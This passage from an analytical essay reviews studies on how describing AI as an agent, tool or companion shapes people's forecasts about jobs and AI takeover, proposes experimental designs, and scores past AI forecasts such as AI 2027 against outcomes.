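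Field's preferred explanation is what respondents have read. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among those who knew it, 29% expected future AIs to be tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found a larger difference for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew that term thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others, but that 15% is about four people.

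Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The figures fit equally well with the opposite explanation, that people read the research because they already worry about AI. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. The adversarial collaboration was a stronger test than a few minutes of reading, and its skeptics barely changed their estimates after reading background material and spending a median of 80 hours on the project. Still, they had kept their low estimates through an earlier debate, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

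Money could influence these views, because people who earn their living from AI have a reason to see it as safe and controllable. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less often pessimistic, and Field's industry respondents were the most inclined to see future AIs as tools and the risks as overstated. But those same respondents disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time, and Amodei, who runs an AI company, is among the most alarmed about jobs. Safety researchers also have a financial interest, since their funding depends on other people taking the risk seriously.

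Closeness to the technology is harder to separate from the rest. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 119 AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average ratings were:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | 25 | 13 |
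| **Risk** | 19 | 35 |
| **Benefit** | 15 | −5 |
| **Overall judgment, from negative to positive** | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did and feared it less. They also thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. When judging a scenario overall, experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave the benefits about twice as much.

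Closeness to AI doesn't always make people calmer, since Field's safety researchers were close to it and weren't calm. In Germany, the experts were also younger than the public group and mostly men, and Brauner and colleagues found many of them through their own contacts. About half of the experts rated their own knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than expert. The study shows that experts and the public differ, but it doesn't show why, because it didn't measure what anyone took AI to be.

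The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a less obvious effect of closeness in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who produced the evidence about a missile's accuracy knew the weaknesses of that evidence and had some doubts. Those who were committed to the missile but relied on other people's evidence were the most confident. The missile's opponents and people who supported rival weapons doubted its accuracy most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, so MacKenzie called the pattern the "certainty trough".

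In AI, the trough might contain executives, investors and consultants who depend on the technology but don't train it. That position could make them more certain than the engineers, both that AI is a dependable tool and that their forecasts are right. The studies described here can't test this because they compare average opinions or single estimates, while MacKenzie's claim is about how sure people are. Field also combines engineers and researchers into one "industry" group and doesn't record how closely any of them work with the most advanced models.

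### How a study could separate them

Each explanation predicts something different, so a better survey could compare them:

| Explanation | What one would see if it were right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Profession** | The link disappears among people with the same job | Exact occupation, and changes of job over time |
| **Self-selection** | The link is weaker among people who are reluctant to answer | Replies from a random group of non-respondents who are offered much more money |
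| **Reading** | Estimates change after people read, whatever they thought AI was before | What each person has read, and when |
| **Money** | Colleagues with and without a financial stake answer differently | Shares, pay and research grants |
| **Closeness** | Hands-on experience predicts both beliefs better than job title does | Hours spent training or testing models |
| **Certainty trough** | People who rely on AI but don't build it give the narrowest ranges | A range for every forecast, not just one number |
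| **General worldview** | People who fear AI also give high estimates for unrelated disasters | Forecasts about subjects other than AI |

Researchers can then calculate how much of the link remains among people who are alike in some other respect. If *c* is a person's conception of AI, *f* is their forecast and *x* is how much they have read, the remaining correlation is:

(r_cf − r_cx × r_fx) / √[(1 − r_cx²)(1 − r_fx²)]

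Suppose the conception and the forecast correlate at 0.25, and reading correlates with the conception at 0.4 and with the forecast at 0.5. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.25 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05, and the partial correlation is about 0.06, so reading would account for nearly all of the link.

This calculation can also remove a real effect. Someone who comes to see AI as an agent may read about its dangers for that reason and then raise their estimate. The conception shaped the forecast through the reading, but the calculation would attribute the effect to the reading alone. Researchers therefore need to ask the same people repeatedly and see whether their conception, their reading or their estimate changes first. An organization could learn a lot by surveying new employees before they start and again a year later.

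Such a study would have to be much larger than Field's. Measuring a correlation of 0.25 to within 0.05 takes about 1,350 people, and comparisons within professions take more. The 2023 survey of AI researchers reached twice that number, so a study of this size is feasible. Even then, some unmeasured trait, such as an anxious temperament, could influence both the conception and the forecast. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign descriptions of AI to people at random.

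## Testing the link by experiment: changing the description of AI

An experiment can rule out temperament, profession and the other rival explanations by randomly assigning people different descriptions of AI to read. Anxious people, safety researchers and keen followers of AI news are then spread roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' average forecasts differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they read. The order of events is also clear, because everyone reads the description before making the forecast.

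However, experimenters control the text but not what readers come to believe, so they need to ask readers what they now think the system is. Averages can also hide effects, because a text that alarms half its readers and reassures the other half will seem to have had no effect.

### Autonomy and sentience

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two. Autonomy is close to the rational-agent conception, but sentience belongs to none of the four, since a system could pursue goals without feeling anything.

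The research began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults in total. In one, 124 people defined "autonomy" and "sentience". They mostly linked autonomy with independence and control, and sentience with feeling and awareness. In another, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. In the third, 150 people tested draft descriptions.

The researchers then ran four preregistered experiments, whose plans they had published in advance. The 2,702 participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. The autonomous version turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, then stops its calculations to read about wind, while the non-autonomous version stays off until somebody turns it on. The sentient version enjoys the breeze, and the non-sentient version feels nothing.

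The descriptions changed how autonomous people thought Corion was, as intended. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated its autonomy at 75 on average after reading that it was autonomous and at 12 after reading that it wasn't. They also rated how harmful AI in general might be and said whether they would support bans on some advanced AI.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Pauketat and colleagues report the last two experiments in another unit, so their values of d are approximate conversions.

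| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: autonomy varies** | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested | Not significant | Not tested |
| **2: sentience varies** | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 | Not tested | 0.30 |
| **3: both vary** | 741 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant | −0.15 |
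| **4: both vary, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience"** | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

These effects on perceived harm are small. With a d of 0.11, a random person who had read about an autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time.

Pauketat and colleagues' conclusion that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does holds only for the experiments that varied both. In experiments that varied only one, sentience raised perceived threat at least as much as autonomy did. This may be because readers who learned only that Corion, the AI in the text, was sentient also assumed that it was autonomous (d = 1.64). Once the text specified whether Corion was autonomous, describing it as sentient no longer raised perceived threat.

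Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy on other reactions. It increased the impression that Corion had a mind by 2.14, compared with 1.47 for autonomy, and its average effect across all outcomes was 0.90, compared with 0.70.

Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI were much more likely to support them (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar association in survey data: perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it. The experiments don't refute a causal link between perceived harm and support for bans. Even if the correlation were entirely due to perceived harm increasing support, a rise of 0.11 in perceived harm would increase support by only about 0.11 × 0.58 = 0.06. The largest experiment had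 a margin of error of roughly 0.10, so it would probably have missed an effect that small.

The autonomous Corion also abandons its work without permission. Readers may have reacted to this disobedience, but a rational agent need not be disobedient. A rating of whether AI "may be harmful to future generations" gives no probability, date or mechanism for a takeover, so it is not a forecast of one. The experiments didn't ask about jobs or timelines.

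### Changing the name or the metaphor

Another experiment changed only what the system was called. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave 397 people one of ten names for a system that makes or supports decisions, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". People considered computers, robots and computer programs more controllable than artificial intelligence. The name explained 14% of the variation in perceived controllability and 18% of the variation in perceived competence.

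The same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or evaluating job interviews. These ratings are the closest the experiment came to a forecast about jobs, and the system's name made no significant difference to them. The task mattered far more. On a five-point scale, people rated the system about 1.8 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at predicting the weather, while replacing "artificial intelligence" with another name changed the ratings by at most 0.14 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to treat every name as "not a human".

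In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees. Some names for the system changed how much they trusted it. People trusted a "computer program" to assign work about as much as a human manager, but they trusted "artificial intelligence" less. The name used in a questionnaire could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about whether people trust machines to assign work as much as they trust managers.

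In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants in the November 2024 experiment then rated how far they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

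Only the companion video increased these ratings, and it did so again in an experiment with 604 people nine months later. The tool and machine videos affected other attitudes, such as trust, but not beliefs about the models' minds, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as tools or machines. In the later experiment, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues didn't measure what people expected AI to do to society.

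Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing forecasts. They edited seven to eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One used verbs associated with people and made AI the actor, as in "AI is crafting content". The other used plainer verbs or made AI an instrument, as in "AI is being used to produce content". After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 Americans remained, including 97 who had read unedited warnings about AI.

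The wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

For questions about AI replacing human workers, the results were 9.2 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the size the researchers had considered plausible. For questions about humans losing control of AI, they were 7.1 times as likely. The evidence that wording made no difference was weaker for language models alone. The ratio for loss of control was 1.9, which is inconclusive.

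What the articles were about seems to have mattered more than their wording. The table shows how much agreement with statements about losing control changed on a five-point scale:

| What people read | Human-like wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles on language models** | −0.29 | −0.41 |
| **Articles on recommendation systems** | −0.75 | −0.69 |
| **Warnings about AI, unedited** | −0.14 | No such version |

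Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. Before reading, people considered whether humans might rely on AI too much, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn it off. On average, the human-like wording changed the result by only 0.03 points. But agreement fell about 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues don't test that difference, and it may reflect what the two technologies can do as much as how people think of them.

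Reading the warnings in a single session made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but it didn't change their answers about jobs. The warnings were closer to forecasts than to descriptions of AI, so their effect isn't evidence about conceptions of AI.

Describing the same facts with different verbs had little effect, but telling people that an AI sets its own goals made them slightly more worried. A forecaster's verbs may therefore be a useful sign of how the forecaster thinks of AI but do little to make others think of it the same way.

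### What people can imagine and what they expect

A description can also give people a vivid picture of a future they don't believe will happen. For *Envisioning AI futures*, a study from Corvinus University of Budapest, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students who were not studying science or technology. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked them what they thought would happen.

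The students easily imagined bad futures, often drawing on films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Their good futures were mostly vague, or resembled the present with better household appliances. Fifty of the students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it.

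Yet most students didn't expect these disasters to happen as the films show them. They tended to think the films exaggerated real problems and to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. Opposite reactions like this can cancel out in an average. Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half in 2024 and 2025, when students relied more on their own experience of AI.

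The study suggests that researchers should ask people for probabilities and dates, because a story that comes easily to mind may not reflect what someone expects to happen. But it was not an experiment, and 60 students in one city can't represent the public.

### Two questions for AI researchers

Changing a question can have a similar effect to changing a description. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half the respondents gave at least 5%, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

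In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

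The two results are compatible because one question is about how likely an outcome is and the other is about what worries researchers most. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. If both samples held the same views, at least 46% of researchers would give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance or more and still name something else as their main worry.

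The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control was a separate category (4.0%), as were advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could belong to up to three categories, so these four categories together cover at most 10.4%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". But the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", overstates the result, because a question about people's greatest worry can't show that they have no others.

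This comparison is a loose natural experiment because the surveys took place in different years, recruited researchers in different ways and had low response rates, and only the 2023 survey paid respondents. The gap between that survey's two timeline questions is better evidence that wording matters, because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. He told Scientific American that many of the survey's questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven took part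 but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Grace didn't think this should exclude other questions, and said the different concerns together are a reason to be careful.

Grace is right that an open question about worries can't show how likely researchers think extinction is. Dietterich's point about assumptions is a reason to report those assumptions with the answer. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 5%. His doubt that respondents have analysed the question carefully is harder to answer, because 5% may just mean "unlikely" to someone who has never considered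 it.

Neither question reveals what researchers take AI to be. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from researchers' worries that they tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. This is the same circular reasoning that can spoil the coding of forecasts. Someone who sees AI as an agent could still worry most about criminals using it. A few researchers do state a conception in their answers, such as "Nothing, it's just a software."

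Of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. This is a correlation between two beliefs about the future, with the same weaknesses as other survey correlations.

### The missing study

None of these experiments tested whether changing forecasters' conceptions of AI changes their forecasts. They recruited members of the public, most of whom have no practice estimating probabilities, and mainly measured attitudes. Participants saw short texts or videos and answered soon afterwards, so the effects may have faded within days. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure could have a larger effect than one session. Experienced forecasters might react less than the public because they already know a lot about AI. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their estimates in eight weeks.

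A better test would give trained forecasters different descriptions of one real system. Everyone would receive the same facts about its abilities, errors and cost, but chance would decide which conception the text used. Hou and colleagues' method of changing the verb and who performs the action would be a good starting point. Suppose the system succeeds at 60% of programming tasks that take a person a day (an illustrative figure):

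| Description | How it presents the same fact |
|---|---|
| **Neutral** | The success rate on day-long programming tasks is 60%. |
| **Mimicry** | It matches the work of a skilled programmer on 60% of day-long tasks. |
| **Rational agent** | It plans its way through day-long programming tasks and reaches its goal in 60% of them. |
| **Tool** | Programmers who use it get working code for 60% of day-long tasks. |
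| **Optimizer** | It searches for code that passes the tests, and finds it for 60% of day-long tasks. |

These texts might have no effect because wording alone is too weak. A second experiment should therefore add a claim that experts dispute, for example that the system has no aims of its own or that it will develop some. Comparing the two experiments would help separate the effect of words from the effect of beliefs.

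After a short test on the facts, each forecaster would answer three main questions, in random order:

- What share of adults will be working or looking for work in 2035 and 2050?
- How likely is it that AI systems will gain lasting power over humanity against people's wishes by 2100?
- In what year will there be an even chance that AI can do every task, and in what year that it can do every occupation?

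Participants would give a range with each number and write down their reasons. They should also forecast a few things that will be known within a year, so that the researchers can check whether any description made forecasts more accurate. The researchers would wait until the end to ask what kind of thing participants think the system is, because asking earlier could influence their forecasts.

Estimates of takeover risk can range from below 0.1% to above 50%, so an average of the raw percentages would depend largely on a few high estimates. Researchers can compare log-odds instead, ln[p / (1 − p)]. On this scale, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%.

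The main difficulty is finding enough forecasters. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two descriptions, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here *r* is the correlation between people's forecasts before and after reading. Without earlier forecasts, *r* is zero, and detecting an effect of 0.11 would take about 1,300 people per group. If the researchers collect forecasts a few weeks beforehand and *r* is 0.9, about 250 per group would be enough. Detecting an effect of 0.28 would then take only about 40 per group, or 200 for all five descriptions. Karger and colleagues' survey of economic forecasts included only 38 superforecasters, so even the smaller study would probably need to recruit economists and AI researchers too. The researchers should name their main comparison in advance, because testing five descriptions on several forecasts gives them many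 chances to find a difference by luck.

A description may change some people's conception but not others'. Suppose 40% of those who read the tool text and 60% of those who read the agent text end up regarding the system as an agent, and the agent group's average estimate of takeover is 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect of changing someone's conception would then be:

1 point / (0.60 − 0.40) = 5 points

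This holds only for people whose conception of AI the text can change, and only if the text affects their forecasts in no other way. It would not hold if, for example, the word "plans" simply made readers nervous.

If the agent text raised estimates of takeover risk but didn't change job forecasts, that would support the idea that a conception of AI affects safety forecasts more than employment forecasts. If people changed their view of what the system is but kept all their forecasts, that would be evidence against the causal claim, at least for effects that appear this quickly. If their view of the system didn't change either, the text would have been too weak to test the claim. The researchers should also ask everyone to forecast again three months later, without rereading the texts, to find out whether any effect lasts.

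## Comparing forecasts with what happened

An experiment can show whether a conception of AI changes people's forecasts, but not whether it makes those forecasts more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers have to compare forecasts with what later happened. Enough time has passed to do this for many claims about what AI can do, a few about its effects on work, and almost none about takeover.

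### Choosing claims and scoring them

A forecast needs a deadline and a test before it can be scored. *AI 2027* describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, which meets both requirements, although the scorer should decide in advance whose crowd estimate to use. The same passage describes the job market for junior software engineers as "in turmoil", and two honest scorers could keep disagreeing about whether that happened.

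The scorer should list a forecaster's claims before looking up outcomes, because claims that came true are easier to remember. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo "frighteningly accurate". That is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but few people interview writers whose 2021 essays turned out wrong.

Claims about AI's capabilities should be scored separately from claims about its effects, because the errors can go in opposite directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyzes an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but slightly overestimated economic indicators. The overestimate was small enough that it could have been chance.

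For a yes-or-no claim, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

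In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. OpenAI did raise the rating, so the forecast scores 0.49.

A single event can't show who forecasts better. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. If it happens, a person who said 90% will look better than one who said 60% or 30%. But over many such events, the person who says 60% would have the lowest average squared error, 0.24. The other two would both average 0.33, because each is 30 points off.

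Many forecasts about AI estimate a quantity rather than a probability. The scorer can check whether the outcome fell inside the forecaster's stated range and, if not, whether it was above or below it. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each range, about eight in ten of the ranges should contain the outcome.

After scoring the forecasts, researchers can check whether the scores differ by the conception of AI behind each forecast. Coders should classify these conceptions from texts written before the outcomes were known, without seeing the scores.

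### The tournament of 2022

The earlier tournament on threats to humanity, in which experts and superforecasters failed to change one another's minds, also asked about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have known answers. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to do. The Brier scores in this table follow from the published probabilities:

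| Outcome | Superforecasters | Score | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result reached on MATH (competition problems)** | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| **Result reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects)** | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| **Result reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts)** | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| **Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
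| **Average** | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both averages are much worse than the 0.25 a person would score by giving every event a 50% chance. But all four events happened, so a person who gave every claim about AI a 90% chance would have scored 0.01 on these four without knowing anything about the subject. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

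The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air were also far too high.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Neither algorithm uses a conception of AI, so evidently one isn't necessary for a respectable score. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. Knowledge or practice also mattered, since educated members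 of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### The expert panel and the surprise in mathematics

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's series of monthly surveys, and some of its questions now have answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares them with forecasts by panel members, including Todd's own:

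| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026** | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| **Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026** | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026** | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
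| **Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025** | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| **Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026** | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low. This result fits Todd's argument in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but it also counts against several of Todd's numbers. According to Todd, the heads of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

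The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that the median respondent in the December 2024 round of the AI researchers' survey didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that month to one of those prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

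The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast scores 0.16, much better than the 0.86 for Todd's 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. But the deadlines differed, and an expert who said 60% for 2040 may have given 2027 no more than Todd did, so the scores are no evidence that the panel understood AI better.

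Progress on longer tasks has also been faster than the old trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, models would have reached about seven hours. The comparison is rough because METR has moved to new and harder tasks, all with answers it can check.

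### The record of *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare the pace of events with the pace in the scenario, which they helped write. For example, the scenario's leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was valued at that level in October, six months after publication, so by a simple count this prediction came true at a third of the predicted pace.

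Lifland and Kokotajlo combined their measures and estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. The February figure depends on the method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Result |
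|---|---|
| **85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025** | Missed, at 74.5% |
| **Coding agents begin to work more like employees in 2025** | Mostly right |
| **The leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025** | Slightly too low, at about $20 billion |
| **It reaches $38 billion by September 2026** | Much too low, at about $65 billion |
| **The stock market rises 30% in 2026** | Almost certainly wrong |
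| **AI surpasses every human at every task during 2027** | Not yet known |

The September 2026 figures, from Todd, compare the story's company with Anthropic. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (Xinhua, December 2026) puts the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 on December 4, only a few percent above where it began the year.

This is a good record for such a specific story, but it mostly tests trend extrapolation, because its writers explain that they forecast 2025 and 2026 largely by extending straight lines on graphs. The story's conception of AI matters to its forecast of agents that speed up AI research, which drive the plot only from 2027.

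Early evidence on that part has been more favorable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the story. The most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance.

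Scoring that model at 0.92 would be premature, though, because METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, which is less than in the story. There, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and since that makes up about half of all progress, the overall speedup is 1.25 times.

Forecasters also keep revising their forecasts, so a scorer has to decide which version counts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this point when it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. By August the median date was November 2027. Revising in response to evidence is sensible, but each version should keep its own date and score, because otherwise whoever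 updates last will appear to have been right from the start.

### The record of *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is harder to score because its main claim spans decades. A few of its claims are more specific, including the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

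That prediction has held so far, but narrowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on a standard test. Good Judgment disputes earlier claims of this kind in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noting that superforecasters were still well ahead early in 2026 on questions drawn from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Professional forecasters also beat the AI systems in the tournament described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, where the AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. Parity would not refute the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out AI doing meaningfully better.

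Their broader claim is that people and organizations adopt technology slowly. The evidence so far is mixed. According to an analysis by Brookings, fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI, and Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that 15% of workers were using it daily in May 2026. But the share of work done with AI's help has grown faster than most of the expert panel expected, and so has AI companies' revenue. Even the 421 people in Epoch AI's survey, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, underestimated that revenue. Their median forecast for 2025 was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

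Some readers came to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor after GPT-5 disappointed. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two replied that these readers might not have understood their thesis. This suggests that whether a new model is weak or strong is not evidence for or against it.

In July 2026, Narayanan added that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is a reasonable limit on a forecast, but it could also be used to explain away almost any failure. The doubled pace that METR estimates might be the start of such a discontinuity or an ordinary gain from better tools. To keep the thesis testable, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say in advance how large an acceleration would count as a discontinuity.

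### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Large job losses from AI haven't appeared in national figures, but there are signs of trouble for young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

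Statistics Canada researchers found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for young workers generally.

The American and French studies partly deal with this by comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones. But exposed jobs may differ in other ways, and Brookings, writing before the August study, lists pandemic hiring sprees, suitability for remote work, and tariffs. It also describes research finding that advertisements for exposed jobs began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and around when interest rates rose. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had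 adopted AI.

A real effect on young workers could easily be invisible in total employment. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers (an illustrative figure). If their employment falls by 19% and nobody else's changes, total employment falls by about 0.4%, which an ordinary year's growth would hide.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment by now. *AI 2027* says that by late 2026 AI will have taken some jobs and created others, a claim consistent with almost any evidence.

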